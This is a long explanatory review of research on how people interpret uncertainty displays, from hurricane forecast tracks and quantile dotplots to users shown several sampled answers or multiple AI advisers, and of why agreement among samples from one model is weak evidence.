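Tracks also caused a misreading, though a milder one. Students expected weaker winds far from the centre, where the lines were sparse, and this effect was about twice as strong with tracks as with the cone. Many in both groups also missed the main message, that forecasters become less certain of the path over time. Only 53% of those who saw tracks and 39% of those who saw the cone said the display showed this.

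Displays that don't show individual cases can also reduce such errors. Liu and colleagues tested four displays of where a storm might be at one moment. Replacing a single two-thirds region with three nested bands made viewers' damage ratings fall more gradually with distance from the centre, as they should when the probability falls gradually. A sample of possible positions, each marked with a symbol for the storm's strength, had a similar effect. A sample drawn as circles the size of the storm did no better than the single region.

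### When one track crosses the viewer's town

A drawn track is one of many possible paths. Forecasters could run the model again and get a slightly different set, so it is largely luck whether a line passes through a particular town or just beside it. The density of lines in the area indicates the risk.

Padilla and colleagues tested whether people understand this by showing 43 students pairs of oil platforms about 100 km apart, with one platform always on a track. The platform closer to the centre of the forecast was always at greater risk. Students chose the farther platform as likely to suffer more damage in 304 of 688 trials when it was on a track, but in only 12 of 688 when the closer one was. The effect persisted in a second experiment that let students answer "equal damage".

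Drawing more tracks might help, since each one then looks less important. Padilla (2018), in *Visual-spatial biases in ensemble cognition*, showed 200 students forecasts with either 9, 17, 33 or 65 tracks. In half the trials, one track crossed the platform. In the other half, Padilla moved that track to the opposite side of the forecast and left the rest unchanged.

| Tracks shown | Extra damage expected when a track crossed the platform (scale of 1 to 7) | Students who knew that other paths were possible |
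|---|---|---|
| 9 | 1.71 | 63% |
| 17 | 1.28 | 54% |
| 33 | 1.18 | 54% |
| 65 | 1.56 | 42% |

The effect was 30% smaller with 33 tracks than with 9, but with 65 it was almost as large as with 9. One possible reason is that a dense display looks complete. Among students who saw 65 tracks, those who believed the display showed every possible path were more influenced by the track that crossed the platform.

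Instructions reduced this mistake more than extra tracks did. Padilla showed 40 students a short video about how forecasters make such displays, and another 40 a longer one that also described the mistake and let them practise avoiding it. With 9 tracks, the effect fell from 1.70 points to 0.96 after the short video and to 0.66 after the longer one. After the longer video, 90% of students correctly answered that touching a track doesn't make a place more likely to be hit, but the group still expected more damage when a track touched the platform.

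Designers who draw only some of an ensemble's tracks have to decide which ones. Liu (2017), in *Effective Visualizations of the Uncertainty in Hurricane Forecasts*, starts with 1,000 tracks and finds the middle one, then the middle track of each half, and so on. Three rounds produce 7 tracks and four produce 15. The 15 tracks span the middle 87.5% of the ensemble, leaving one sixteenth on each side. In preliminary results from 56 participants, damage ratings fell more gradually with distance from the centre when people saw 63 tracks than when they saw 7, while 15 tracks made no detectable difference.

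### Countable dots and successive draws

A quantile dotplot applies a similar idea to a single number. It divides a probability distribution into parts of equal probability and shows one dot for each. Suppose a bus is expected in 10 minutes, with a normally distributed error and a standard deviation of 2 minutes. In a plot with 20 dots, each dot represents a 5% chance. Three dots fall before the 8-minute mark, so a passenger who will reach the stop in 8 minutes can count them and estimate the chance of missing the bus at about 15%, close to the exact figure of 16%.

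The dots are evenly spaced through the distribution, which keeps the count accurate. If the software drew 20 arrival times at random, the number before the 8-minute mark would usually be from one to five. Ten answers sampled from a language model are also random draws, so a plot with one dot per answer would look just as precise but be much less reliable.

Kay, Kola and colleagues (2016), in *When (ish) is My Bus?*, found that people's estimates of probability varied less with quantile dotplots than with smooth curves. Fernandes, Walls and colleagues (2018) then tested decisions in *Uncertainty Displays Using Quantile Dotplots or CDFs Improve Transit Decision-Making*, where participants chose when to leave for a bus and earned more for better choices. With 50-dot plots, their decisions achieved 97% of the best possible expected payoff, 5 percentage points more than with a single predicted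 time, and were more consistent. Plots of cumulative probability worked almost as well. Both kinds of plot led to better decisions than text descriptions of uncertainty, whose usefulness depended on which probability they gave.

A hypothetical outcome plot shows one draw at a time in a rapid animation, and viewers judge the probability of an outcome by how often it appears. This is particularly useful for comparing two quantities. Suppose the forecast for each of two towns ranges from about 8 to 12 °C, but the first town is half a degree warmer in every ensemble member. Error bars for the two towns would overlap almost completely, so viewers might conclude that either town could be warmer, whereas the animation would show the first town as warmer in every frame.

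Hullman, Resnick and Adar (2015) compared these animations with error bars and with violin plots, which show the shape of a distribution. In *Hypothetical Outcome Plots Outperform Error Bars and Violin Plots for Inferences about Reliability of Variable Ordering*, they report that people judged relationships between two or three quantities much more accurately with the animations. For most questions about a single quantity, people did about equally well with all three displays.

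The designs that produce the least biased estimates don't always produce the best decisions. Kale, Kay and Hullman found this in *Visual Reasoning Strategies for Effect Size Judgments and Decisions* (2021), which compared intervals, smooth curves, quantile dotplots and hypothetical outcome plots. Animation can also mislead. Two of Liu and colleagues' hurricane displays cycled through possible positions at a single moment, but 41% of the people who saw them thought they showed time passing.

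### Forecasts that jump between runs

Weather services issue a new ensemble every 6 to 12 hours, so their users also see how the forecast changes from run to run. Richardson (2024), in *Evaluating the consistency of ensemble forecasts*, studies what meteorologists call jumpiness, when a new ensemble seems to contradict the previous one. Suppose Monday's ensemble shows a tropical cyclone reaching land somewhere in Texas or Louisiana. Tuesday's run is consistent with Monday's if it narrows the risk to the border between the two states, but not if it moves the risk to the eastern Gulf coast, which no member had reached on Monday. After such a jump, Wednesday's run may move the risk back.

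Even reliable forecasts sometimes change a lot. If a reliable ensemble gives a 10% chance of landfall in Florida, the storm should hit Florida on one in ten such occasions, and later forecasts must then shift towards Florida. Richardson describes a different problem, in which a later forecast shows an outcome that was entirely absent from the earlier ensemble, which is supposed to cover the plausible possibilities.

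In an unusually bad case, Hurricane Laura in 2020, ECMWF's forecast tracks changed so much between runs that forecasters at the National Hurricane Center had trouble assessing which parts of the Gulf coast were at risk. Other global ensembles did not change in the same way, which suggests that the weather alone did not cause the problem.

Richardson explains why this reduces users' confidence. After a jump, a forecaster must either move the warnings, and perhaps move them back the next day, or keep warning people about a risk that the latest run no longer shows. Either choice can look like a mistake. In a survey he cites, US warning coordinators described inconsistency as a key problem that affected credibility. Some hurricane forecasters therefore adjust their official predictions to make them change less. In a 2011 simulation by McLay, jumpier ensemble forecasts also led to higher costs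 for a decision-maker.

Burgeno and Joslyn expected the same loss of trust among the public. In their snow game, students saw one forecast on Monday and another on Tuesday, both for Wednesday. In their laboratory's earlier experiments, inconsistent forecasts had reduced trust, though less than inaccurate ones did. This time, inconsistency increased trust, and more so when the students also saw probabilities. The researchers suggest that the change in forecast alerted students to the uncertainty and made them more cautious.

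These findings may be compatible with Richardson's account. The students saw only two forecasts for each storm, so the prediction could change once but not change back. They were also making their own decisions in a game, while a professional forecaster has to defend changes to a public warning.

An assistant's answer may also change when someone asks the same question twice, but for a different reason. Tuesday's weather forecast uses observations that were not available on Monday, so it makes sense to trust it more, as participants in Burgeno and Joslyn's earlier work did. A second answer from the same model with the same information is only another sample, so users gain nothing by preferring it because it is newer.

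Ensembles can reduce jumpiness because averaging removes some chance variation. Richardson cites research in which ECMWF's ensemble mean changed less between runs than its single unperturbed forecast. Sampling several answers should have the same effect. In the bridge example, two people who each see one answer will get different ones 46% of the time. If each sees ten samples, A will be the most common answer for both about 90% of the time. However, their counts for A will differ by two or more nearly half the time, so a display with exact counts would still seem to change for no reason.

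### From weather maps to written answers

Joslyn's results apply most directly to an assistant, because her students read the chance of freezing in a sentence. "20 out of 100 days like this" closely resembles "three of my ten attempts gave a different answer". But the students' number was the chance of the event they had to prepare for, whereas the assistant's number is only how often its answers differed. The students also learned each day's outcome immediately, whereas a user may never find out whether an answer was right.

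The drawings work because temperatures, arrival times and storm positions have a place on a scale or a map, which most written answers lack. Viewers can see at a glance where the values cluster and how far they spread. This takes little skill. Padilla and colleagues cite research in which children as young as four could judge the average size of a group of objects.

Some answers from a language model fit on such a scale. Suppose a model gives 1931 as the year a bridge opened in seven samples, 1932 in two and 1894 in one. On a timeline, the user would see at once that 1932 is a small disagreement and 1894 a large one, which the agreement share of 0.7 doesn't show.

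Liu could find the middle track because the tracks ran from left to right. Ten paragraphs about the causes of chest pain have no such order, so there is no middle one to find and no way to choose a few spaced evenly between two extremes. If each answer has 200 words, the user needs about eight minutes to read all ten at 250 words a minute. She must also notice that the third answer's advice is to call an ambulance and the seventh's is to rest. Software can group the answers by meaning and count them, but the counts don't show how much the difference between two groups matters.

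## What happens when people see several answers from one AI?

When people see one AI give conflicting answers, they think less of it and follow it less often. But they seem to become about as wary of its right answers as of its wrong ones, so their judgement doesn't clearly improve. When the answers agree, almost everyone follows them, including people who had answered correctly before they read the AI's wrong answer.

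Studies measure trust, comprehension or reliance, and a display can change one without changing the others. Trust is usually a rating, such as how capable the AI seems on a scale from 1 to 7. Comprehension is how many questions about a text people answer correctly after reading it. Reliance is a measure of behavior, such as whether people's final answers match the AI's. Lower trust and reliance are improvements only when the AI is wrong.

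### One, two or three passages

Lee, Son and colleagues (2024), in *One vs. Many*, ran the most direct test, with 252 people in the United States and Britain. Each person first answered which European country has the most Nobel laureates in science, then read one, two or three passages from an AI assistant called Infomigo. Some passages gave the right answer, the United Kingdom, and the others said Germany. Eighteen people read each of the 14 possible sequences of right and wrong passages. Afterwards, everyone answered three questions about the text and rated the AI's capacity.

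The passages began as real output from ChatGPT, which ran on GPT-3.5 at the time. The researchers repeated the question until the model had produced one right passage and one wrong one. They edited both to give matching details, then had ChatGPT paraphrase them to make the rest. Any two passages therefore differed only in their wording or in the country they gave as the answer. This keeps the comparison simple, but real samples vary in more ways. When the same team examined 60 pairs of ChatGPT responses, some pairs gave the same main answer but different supporting details, or many more details in one response than in the other.

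The researchers used a regression to estimate the effect of disagreement between passages while holding the other factors fixed. The table shows this effect in standard deviations.

| | All participants | Two passages | Three passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived capacity of the AI | −0.16 | −0.18 | −0.13 |
| Comprehension | +0.13 | +0.11 | no significant effect |

These effects are small. Across all participants, the 95% confidence intervals are −0.23 to −0.09 for perceived capacity and 0.07 to 0.20 for comprehension. Some participants said that the conflict made them stop and compare the passages. Comprehension improved on the question about the country and on one about a detail that differed between the British and German versions. Disagreement made no significant difference on a question about a detail that was the same in every passage.

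The evidence for better comprehension is weaker than the evidence for lower trust. People whose passages disagreed rated the AI lower on average, but their average comprehension was about the same as everyone else's. This comparison is fair because in both groups half the passages were right and the first passage was right half the time. The gain in comprehension appears only in the regression, which also includes the share of right passages. Passages disagree exactly when some but not all of them are right, so the regression can't clearly separate the effect of disagreement from the effect of that share. Part of the gain may come from people with mixed passages having at least one right passage to read, while people with only wrong passages had none.

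Lee and colleagues suggest that three passages didn't help because they took more effort to read and many people simply followed the majority. They recommend showing one answer when a model is right more than 90% of the time and two when it is less accurate. But when they simulated assistants of different accuracy by resampling their data, the benefit of two passages grew as accuracy rose. If a model is right 98% of the time, about 96% of pairs contain two correct passages, so disagreement between passages can't explain a benefit at that level. The benefit might come from reading the same facts twice, or from chance differences between groups of 18 people.

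### Who changed their minds

Lee and colleagues also counted how many people switched from their first answer to the AI's. When the passages disagreed, the researchers treated the answer that most passages gave as the AI's.

| Passages | Began wrong, AI right: adopted the AI's answer | Began right, AI wrong: adopted the AI's answer |
|---|---|---|
| One | 11 of 12 | 3 of 3 |
| Two, in agreement | 14 of 14 | 7 of 7 |
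| Three, in agreement | 11 of 12 | 8 of 9 |
| Total with no disagreement | 36 of 38 (95%) | 18 of 19 (95%) |
| Three, one of which disagreed | 27 of 38 (71%) | 11 of 16 (69%) |

Of the 19 people who began with the right answer and then read only wrong passages, 18 gave it up. When one passage dissented, 11 of 16 did, so the dissenting passage seems to have protected some people from a wrong majority. But a dissenting passage also stopped about as large a share of people from learning the right answer.

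The groups are very small, so the 95% confidence interval for 11 of 16 people (69%) runs from about 41% to 89%. Fisher's exact test, which is standard for small samples, suggests that the drop from 95% to 71% among people who began wrong is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.01). The drop from 95% to 69% among people who began right is less certain (p = 0.07). The evidence that disagreement kept people from accepting right answers is therefore stronger than the evidence that it kept them from accepting wrong ones. Everyone also answered the same question, and the results might differ for another.

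Of the 54 people who saw two wrong passages and one right one, 38 had begun with a wrong answer. Disagreement between passages might help this group most. The right passage could have corrected them, but the published counts don't show how often it did.

Participants who noticed the conflict said they chose the passage that seemed more logical or fluent, or that matched what they already believed. Logic and fluency can't have helped much, because the researchers had edited the right and wrong passages to be nearly identical in structure and detail.

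### Ten answers at once

Swoopes, Holloway and Glassman (2025) tested a larger set of answers with 19 participants, mostly graduate students. Each participant got one of four questions: who invented the lightbulb, whether Jupiter is denser than Saturn, how to balance work and life, or a logic riddle. They saw a single GPT-4 answer to it, ten answers, and another ten with similar sentences marked in colour. Each time, they filled in standard questionnaires about workload, trust, and how human the AI seemed.

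The researchers found no significant difference between the three conditions on any of the questionnaires, but the study had too few people to show that seeing ten answers has no effect. When 19 people each try both versions of a display, a study has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about two thirds of a standard deviation, and a lower chance of detecting a smaller one. Detecting a difference of 0.16 standard deviations, the size of the drop in perceived capacity in Lee and colleagues' test, would take roughly 300 people. Reif and colleagues cite Swoopes and colleagues' study as evidence that a single response fosters undue trust, but its results don't show this.

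In the interviews, people interpreted the same kind of display differently. Several took agreement among the answers as confirmation. One said that if the main answer were always the same, "I wouldn't even check Google". Another said that a mix of answers showed the AI had no idea what it was talking about. But a participant who saw varied answers about the lightbulb thought the variety showed that the AI was knowledgeable, "whether some of the facts are true or not". Another trusted the AI more when it gave ten answers to the question about work and life, because there was always something to approve of.

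The riddle shows the danger of assuming an answer is right because most of the responses agree on it. Keira and Clarissa have brothers, and Olive has a sister. Keira is the oldest in her family, and the other two are the youngest in theirs. Which of them has an elder brother? The answer is Clarissa. Eight of the ten answers that Swoopes and colleagues reproduce begin by naming Keira, who can't have an elder brother because she is the oldest. The other two begin with Clarissa. The researchers ask what would happen if a model produced the wrong answer more often than the right one, as it does in their example.

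To use a set of answers, people must be able to see how they vary. Reif and colleagues tested this with short descriptions of monsters and places for a fantasy game, shown either as a list or as a graph that merges shared words into branching paths. People were 12 percentage points more accurate with the graph when judging which of two sets was more varied. When they answered specific questions about 20 outputs, such as which name appeared most often, they were 6 points more accurate with the list. So people may get a good sense of the overall spread from a display and still misread the details. These comparisons involved only 36 and 26 people, after the researchers excluded those who had not finished with both displays.

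### Contradictions within one answer

Some of the answers to the riddle contradict themselves. One names Keira at the start and Clarissa at the end. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, studied the effect of such contradictions. They gave 308 people eight difficult questions, each with two possible answers and a response from a fictional AI called Theta. Half of Theta's answers were wrong, and half of its responses included an explanation. People agreed with a wrong answer 83.3% of the time when its explanation was consistent, and 69.7% of the time when the explanation contradicted itself.

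One of these explanations from Theta puts more than two thirds of South America's population in Brazil. But it then gives populations of about 213 million for Brazil and about 430 million for the continent, which makes Brazil's share roughly half.

Readers can find a contradiction of this kind in a single answer, without comparing samples. It may also give them what they need to correct the mistake, as the population figures do here, whereas two conflicting samples show only that at least one of them is wrong. Such contradictions can also occur without spread among samples, and vice versa. Ten samples could repeat the same self-contradictory explanation, or ten coherent explanations could support different answers, as the passages in Lee and colleagues' test did. Kim and colleagues' result is therefore only indirect evidence about showing several samples.

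The contradictions arose by accident when ChatGPT wrote the responses. They appeared in 3 of the 12 explanations for wrong answers and none of the 12 for right ones, so the experiment couldn't show how a contradiction affects trust in a right answer. People may also have doubted those three wrong answers for other reasons.

In a smaller study, Kim and colleagues watched 16 people use ChatGPT and found that they noticed contradictions and changes between answers. One participant saw the date of Tesla's first car change from 2008 to 2006, asked further questions, and reached the right answer. But when participants repeated their tasks with follow-up prompts, they changed their final answer in only 3 of 47 cases. Some became more confident because ChatGPT had given the same answer several times. However, answers within one conversation are weaker evidence than separate samples, because the model's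 earlier answers are part of the input for the next one.

### When caution makes people less accurate

In *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*, Chen, Kim and colleagues (2025) had 604 people answer the same kind of questions in August 2025 with responses written by GPT-4o. They put contradictions into half of the right responses and half of the wrong ones. Agreement with the AI fell from 85% when its response was consistent to 62% when it contradicted itself.

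Whether the answer was right had no reliable effect on agreement. People agreed slightly more often with wrong answers (80%) than with right ones (71%), perhaps because most people get these questions wrong. The contradictions made people more cautious, but Chen and colleagues didn't test whether people became more cautious about wrong answers than about right ones.

The table shows how often people would be right if agreement fell equally for both. On a question with two options, anyone who rejects the AI's answer chooses the other one.

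| How often the AI is right | People right, at 85% agreement | People right, at 62% agreement |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 80% | 71% | 57% |
| 95% | 82% | 61% |

The AI in these experiments was right half the time, so general caution would neither help nor harm. With a more accurate assistant, the same caution would make people wrong more often. Chen and colleagues note that their participants probably saw more unreliable responses than they would in ordinary use.

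Caution is more useful if it is limited to answers that are likely to be wrong. On questions with two options, following the AI less often helps only if the AI is right less than half the time on the questions where people become cautious. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, contradictions couldn't help people spot wrong answers because they were equally common in right and wrong ones, whereas in Kim and colleagues' responses they appeared only in wrong answers. The benefit of showing several samples similarly depends on how well disagreement among them predicts errors.

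The table is also based on the assumption that people can only accept or reject an answer. Participants in this experiment had no sources to consult, but someone using an assistant at home can usually look things up. If that person doubts a right answer, they spend a few minutes checking it instead of making a mistake. An experiment would test the display better if participants could check answers and researchers recorded how long they spent doing so.

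What people know about language models may also matter. Before the questions, some of Chen and colleagues' participants watched a roughly five-minute video that presented language models as machines and described how they generate text. These people agreed with self-contradictory responses only 57% of the time, and contradictions reduced agreement more in this group than among people who saw no video. As with Padilla's instructions on reading hurricane tracks, a short explanation changed how people used what they saw. But it's unclear whether the video made them better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

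Designers can also make an assistant give opposing answers. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) had a model argue both that a claim was true and that it was false. In their experiments with 80 people, seeing both sides reduced over-reliance on the model, but people did not do significantly better than with a search engine. This doesn't show spread, because the model argues both sides even when all its samples would give the same verdict.

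### Finding errors in a longer text

A biography or a description of a photograph usually contains both right and wrong claims. Readers need to find the wrong ones, and a general loss of trust does little to help them.

*RELIC* (Cheng, Zouhar and colleagues, 2023) presents an interface that shows one text and marks how many other samples support each claim. Clicking on a detail lists the alternatives from the other samples. Ten people used it to check a biography of Don Featherstone, creator of the pink plastic flamingo. They gave it 5.7 out of 7 for ease of use, but rated their confidence while using it at only 4.6. The study had no comparison group and used only one biography, so it can't show whether the interface helped people find more errors.

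Study participants interpreted the same count of supporting samples differently. Some deleted any claim that most of the samples left out, while one kept minor details as long as no sample contradicted them. When the samples gave several years for an event, all after 2000, one participant changed "2007" to "2000s", much as a forecaster might give a range instead of a single value. Another kept a phrase that no other sample supported because it seemed plausible.

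Before building the interface, Cheng and colleagues watched five people compare samples by hand. None generated more than five samples per question, and one said they would pick three at random to read even if ten were available. Most users would probably do no more than this, so if an assistant simply lists ten long answers, people may not compare them.

*Surfacing Variations to Calibrate Perceived Reliability of MLLM-generated Image Descriptions* reports the most encouraging result. Fifteen blind or low-vision people had up to four minutes per image to point out unreliable claims, working from a single description, a list of nine, or a summary of how the nine agreed and differed. The researchers checked the claims against the image. The table covers 45 trials for each format and leaves out matters of opinion.

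| | One description | List of nine | Summary of nine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims rightly flagged as false or speculative | 18 | 69 | 91 |
| Claims wrongly flagged | 5 | 17 | 13 |
| Share of flags that were right | 78% | 80% | 88% |
| Perceived reliability (1 to 7) | 5.8 | 4.8 | 3.9 |

People who saw the variation flagged about four to five times as many bad claims, and their flags were right at least as often. Lower trust therefore came with better error detection, which the experiments with short questions had not clearly shown. One likely reason is that participants could reject a single claim, such as the shape of a bottle, and keep the rest of the description.

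The size of the improvement is uncertain. Nine descriptions contain more errors than one, so people had more to find, and the researchers don't report what share of the errors people missed. They also chose difficult images and told participants to look for unreliable claims, which people may not do in everyday use. Three models each produced three of the nine descriptions, so the results combine the spread within each model with disagreement between models.

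When participants had several descriptions, they gave inconsistency as the reason for about 95% of their flags. Relying on inconsistency sometimes misled them. One participant flagged a correct mention of Romania on a map because only some of the descriptions included it. Relying on inconsistency also left participants little chance of finding an error that all nine descriptions shared. One participant said she felt "pretty secure" about the points on which all the models agreed.

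## How do people weigh agreement and disagreement among advisers?

People generally treat agreement among advisers as strong evidence, often even when all the advisers rely on the same source. When advisers disagree, people tend to lose confidence and keep their own first answer, whether or not it is right. The response to agreement matters for AI assistants because a display of their sampled answers will often show full agreement. However, most of the experiments used separate advisers, and agreement among ten samples from one model is much weaker evidence than agreement among ten independent advisers.

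### Panels of one, three or five AI advisers

In *More Isn't Always Better*, Tsuchiya and Baba (2026) ran an online experiment with 348 people. Each person judged 50 cases of one of three kinds: whether an American earned more than $50,000 a year, whether a defendant would reoffend within two years, or whether someone at a speed-dating event would want to meet their partner again. They gave a first answer, read advice from one, three or five AI advisers, and then gave a final answer.

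The advisers were decision trees, simple models that classify a case by applying a series of tests to it. Tsuchiya and Baba picked trees that were each right on exactly 35 of the 50 cases (70%) but often differed on individual cases. GPT-4o put the main reasons for each tree's classifications into words.

Before they saw any advice, people were right 64% of the time. On income, people with three advisers were right 73.7% of the time, compared with 70.6% for people with one. On dating, the medians were 68% with three advisers and 64% with one. The number of advisers made no significant difference on reoffending, and five advisers were not significantly better than one on any task. If the trees' errors had been independent, a majority vote would have been right 78% of the time with three trees and 84% with five. The real figures were probably lower because the trees learned from the same 500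 cases.

The next table shows how often people switched to a three-adviser panel's answer when most of the panel contradicted their first answer.

| Task | Panel unanimous and right | Panel unanimous and wrong | Panel split, majority right | Panel split, majority wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 90% | 79% | 46% | 40% |
| Reoffending | 54% | 58% | 31% | 25% |
| Dating | 59% | 68% | 37% | 35% |

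On the income task, people who started with the right answer kept it 21% of the time when all three advisers contradicted them and 60% of the time when one adviser agreed with them. That one adviser's support preserved many right answers, but it also stopped people from correcting wrong ones. On every task, people switched to wrong answers about as often as to right ones. They responded to how much the advisers agreed and had little sense of whether the advisers were right.

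The figures for unanimously wrong panels are rough, because people whose first answer was right rarely faced one. On reoffending, the scores vary so much between people that nearly everyone must have either always kept their answer or never kept it, probably because most had only one or two such cases.

With five advisers, people who disagreed with the majority on the income task switched 88% of the time when the advisers were unanimous, 74% when one dissented and 30% when two did. The switching rate fell in the same order on the other two tasks. Advice improved accuracy on all three tasks when the vote was four to one, but on none when it was three to two. Tsuchiya and Baba think near-even splits confused people.

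If advisers are independent and equally accurate, a three-to-two vote is as informative as a two-to-one vote, because opposing votes cancel out and leave one adviser's opinion. Yet people did benefit from panels that split two to one. This supports the idea that people were confused, although cases that divide five trees may also be harder than cases that divide three.

Losing some trust after a close vote can be reasonable. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* gives the example of 14 independent advisers who are each right 70% of the time. Their majority is right 94% of the time overall, but only 85% when the vote is eight to six. Similarly, in Tsuchiya and Baba's experiment, people's confidence rose after unanimous advice on every task and fell after a two-to-one split.

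Tsuchiya and Baba attribute the influence of unanimous panels partly to social pressure, but their evidence for this is weak. They compared how often people switched with how much pressure they felt and how intelligent they thought the AI was. Only 3 of the 18 correlations were significant, and chance alone would produce about one. For 88 of the participants, the researchers gave the advisers human faces, names and a conversational tone, but this made no difference to how much people relied on them. People may simply have counted votes, which was sensible in this experiment because unanimous panels were more accurate than the participants.

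Users shown several samples from an assistant could react the same way, but with less justification. Each tree was a separate model built from a different random selection of the data, so agreement among the trees should be stronger evidence than agreement among samples from one model.

### A majority that argues back

In Tsuchiya and Baba's experiment, people read each adviser's opinion once. In *Multi-Agent Consensus as a Cognitive Bias Trigger in Human-AI Interaction* (Lee and Lee, 2026), 127 people in Britain and the United States discussed a factual claim and a question of values with three GPT-4o agents in a group chat. Participants reported their opinion and confidence at the start and after each of four rounds. For one group, all three agents opposed the participant throughout. For another, one agent opposed the participant and two agreed. A third group began the same way, but the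 two agreeing agents changed sides in the third and fourth rounds.

On factual claims, people changed their opinions fastest and furthest when all three agents opposed them, and least when only one did. Their confidence also rose faster when all three opposed them than when one did. By the last round, people whose supporters had switched sides one by one were 0.77 standard deviations more confident than people who had faced a single opponent throughout. Lee and Lee suggest that gradual agreement can feel like accumulating evidence even when nobody has added any. The differences were smaller and less consistent on questions of values.

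Lee and Lee conclude that dissent slows people down and makes them think more carefully. But the people who faced one opponent also had two agents on their side, so they had less reason to change their minds, and the design can't separate these two explanations. The experiment also measured changes of opinion, not accuracy, so it can't show whether slower change led to better answers.

In what they wrote afterwards, some participants questioned whether the agents were independent. When agents sounded repetitive or scripted, participants often suspected coordinated pressure and held on to their own view more firmly. Some dismissed the agents that agreed with them as "yes-men" and took the dissenter more seriously. They had some reason to be suspicious, because the researchers had assigned each agent its position, so the agreement gave no information about the truth.

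### One model's advice, split into parts

Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, studied something closer to the case of a single model whose own answers agree or conflict. They asked 240 people whether the prices of used cars were reasonable or too high. In separate requests, GPT-5.1 had assessed each car from its photographs, from its technical details, and from both together. All participants saw the verdict based on both. Half also saw the other two verdicts, which sometimes agreed and sometimes conflicted.

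The researchers chose the cars so that the overall verdict was right 75% of the time, whether or not the partial verdicts agreed. Agreement therefore did not make the advice more likely to be right, but people acted as if it did.

| | Followed right advice, parts hidden | Followed right advice, parts shown | Rejected wrong advice, parts hidden | Rejected wrong advice, parts shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
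| Partial verdicts agreed | 70.8% | 80.0% | 37.5% | 25.0% |
| Partial verdicts conflicted | 68.8% | 69.4% | 46.2% | 46.7% |

People followed the advice more often when they could see that the partial verdicts agreed, whether the advice was right or wrong, but seeing a conflict didn't change what they did. The researchers had predicted that showing the partial verdicts would help most when they conflicted.

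Visible agreement still raised accuracy by 3.8 percentage points on the cars where the verdicts agreed, because three quarters of the advice was right and people followed it more. If people changed their behaviour by the amounts in the table's first row, showing them the agreement would lower their accuracy whenever the AI was right less than about 58% of the time. GPT-4.1's unanimous answers on GPQA were right about that often, so visible agreement might not help on questions that hard.

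Half of each group also saw written explanations. These too made people follow right advice more often, but did not detectably improve how often they rejected wrong advice. People's accuracy was at or below 67% with all four combinations of parts and explanations, although following the AI every time would have given about 75%.

Conflict's lack of effect is surprising, since disagreement clearly reduced switching in Tsuchiya and Baba's panels. This may be because Mishra and colleagues' participants always had an overall verdict to fall back on, while Tsuchiya and Baba's had to settle the disagreement themselves. Mishra and colleagues also didn't explain what a conflict meant or tell participants which verdicts were right, so participants couldn't learn whether conflict was worth noticing. Each row of the table includes only eight cars with wrong advice, so the figures for rejecting wrong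 advice depend heavily on which cars the researchers chose.

### Why ten samples are not ten witnesses

If ten people who each saw an accident give the same account, they are very unlikely to have all made the same mistake. Ten samples from a model are more like ten answers from one witness to the same question, since the samples all come from the same learned probabilities.

Suppose a model answers 100 questions, each with two possible answers. On 70 of them, each sample has a 95% chance of being right. On the other 30, the model learned something false, and each sample has only a 5% chance. Across all 100 questions, a single sample is right 68% of the time on average. The table compares ten samples from this model with ten independent advisers who each have a 68% chance of being right on every question.

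| | Ten samples of one model | Ten independent advisers |
|---|---|---|
| How often all ten agree | 60% | 2% |
| How often they are right when all ten agree | 70% | 99.95% |

The ten samples all agree on most questions, but their agreement raises the chance of a right answer only from 68% to 70%. Nearly all of the remaining 30% are self-consistent errors. The ten advisers rarely all agree and are almost certainly right when they do, so a user who treats the samples like independent advisers would put the chance of error at about one in 1,900 instead of three in ten.

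Disagreement can mislead in a similar way. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* gives a formula for how often at least two members of a panel dissent, and the formula is exact for repeated samples. If each sample has a 90% chance of being right, ten samples will include at least one wrong answer 65% of the time and at least two 26% of the time, but the majority will be right 99.9% of the time. If each sample instead has a 90% chance of being wrong, the user will see the same kind of split just as often, but the majority will be wrong 99.9% of the time.

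The user's own memory may also not be independent of the AI's answer. Suppose she is 70% sure that a bridge opened in 1931 rather than 1932, and an assistant that is right 70% of the time agrees. If her memory and the assistant's answer come from separate sources, she can be 84% sure. If both come from the same web page, which may be right or wrong, she should still be only 70% sure. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) models someone who overlooks this overlap. The overlap makes the AI's advice less valuable, and the person does worse still by counting the shared evidence twice.

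Experts can make the same mistake. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) describes research in which radiologists neglected the dependence between their own information and an AI's prediction. They also gave the AI's prediction too little weight, so people who count shared evidence twice don't necessarily trust an AI too much overall.

### Do people discount agreement that comes from one source?

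Yousif, Aboody and Keil (2019), in *The Illusion of Consensus*, had people read short invented articles and rate their agreement with a claim from 0 to 100. A baseline group read one article for the claim and one against. Two other groups read four articles for it and one against. The four favourable articles each cited a different expert or other source in one of these groups, and all cited the same one in the other. Each experiment had 240 participants. The table shows how much higher agreement was in these two groups than in the baseline group.

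| Topic | Four different sources | One source cited four times |
|---|---|---|
| Japan's economy | +15 | +13 |
| A tax policy in Sweden | +12 | +11 |
| A bear at a local school | +23 | +4 |

On the two economic topics, people were about as convinced by one source cited four times as by four different sources. Most could pick out the sources afterwards, so they had not simply overlooked the repetition. Asking them to identify the sources before they gave their opinion made little difference.

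In another version, Yousif and colleagues first asked which kind of agreement was more believable, and half the participants chose agreement among different sources. Even these participants were not significantly more convinced by four experts than by one. This evidence is weaker than it sounds, because the groups were small and their agreement was 6 points higher with four experts.

When the claim was about a bear, people almost completely ignored the repetition of a single source. Four students who each saw a bear are obviously better evidence than one student quoted in four articles. This is less clear with economists, because four of them may have used the same data. The University of New South Wales article *How can we get better at telling misinformation from reliable expert consensus?* (2022) describes how the psychologist Saoirse Connor Desai and her colleagues tested this explanation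 by repeating the tax experiment and telling some participants that the different sources had used different data and methods. Those participants found several sources more convincing than one repeated source. The same happened with invented election polls when it was clear that the pollsters had worked independently. Even then, people did not completely discount the repeated source.

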